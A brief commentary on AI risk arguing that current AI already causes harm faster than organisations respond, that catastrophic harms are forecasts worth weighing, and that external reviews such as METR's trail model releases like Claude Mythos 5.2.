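On present evidence, AI is already dangerous in the sense that it causes some harm faster than many organisations can respond. Severe and irreversible harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war is still a forecast, but such forecasts deserve some weight when precautions take years to set up. Recursive self-improvement would leave less time for those precautions. Outside reviews already lag behind the models. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 20 October, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 the following month.
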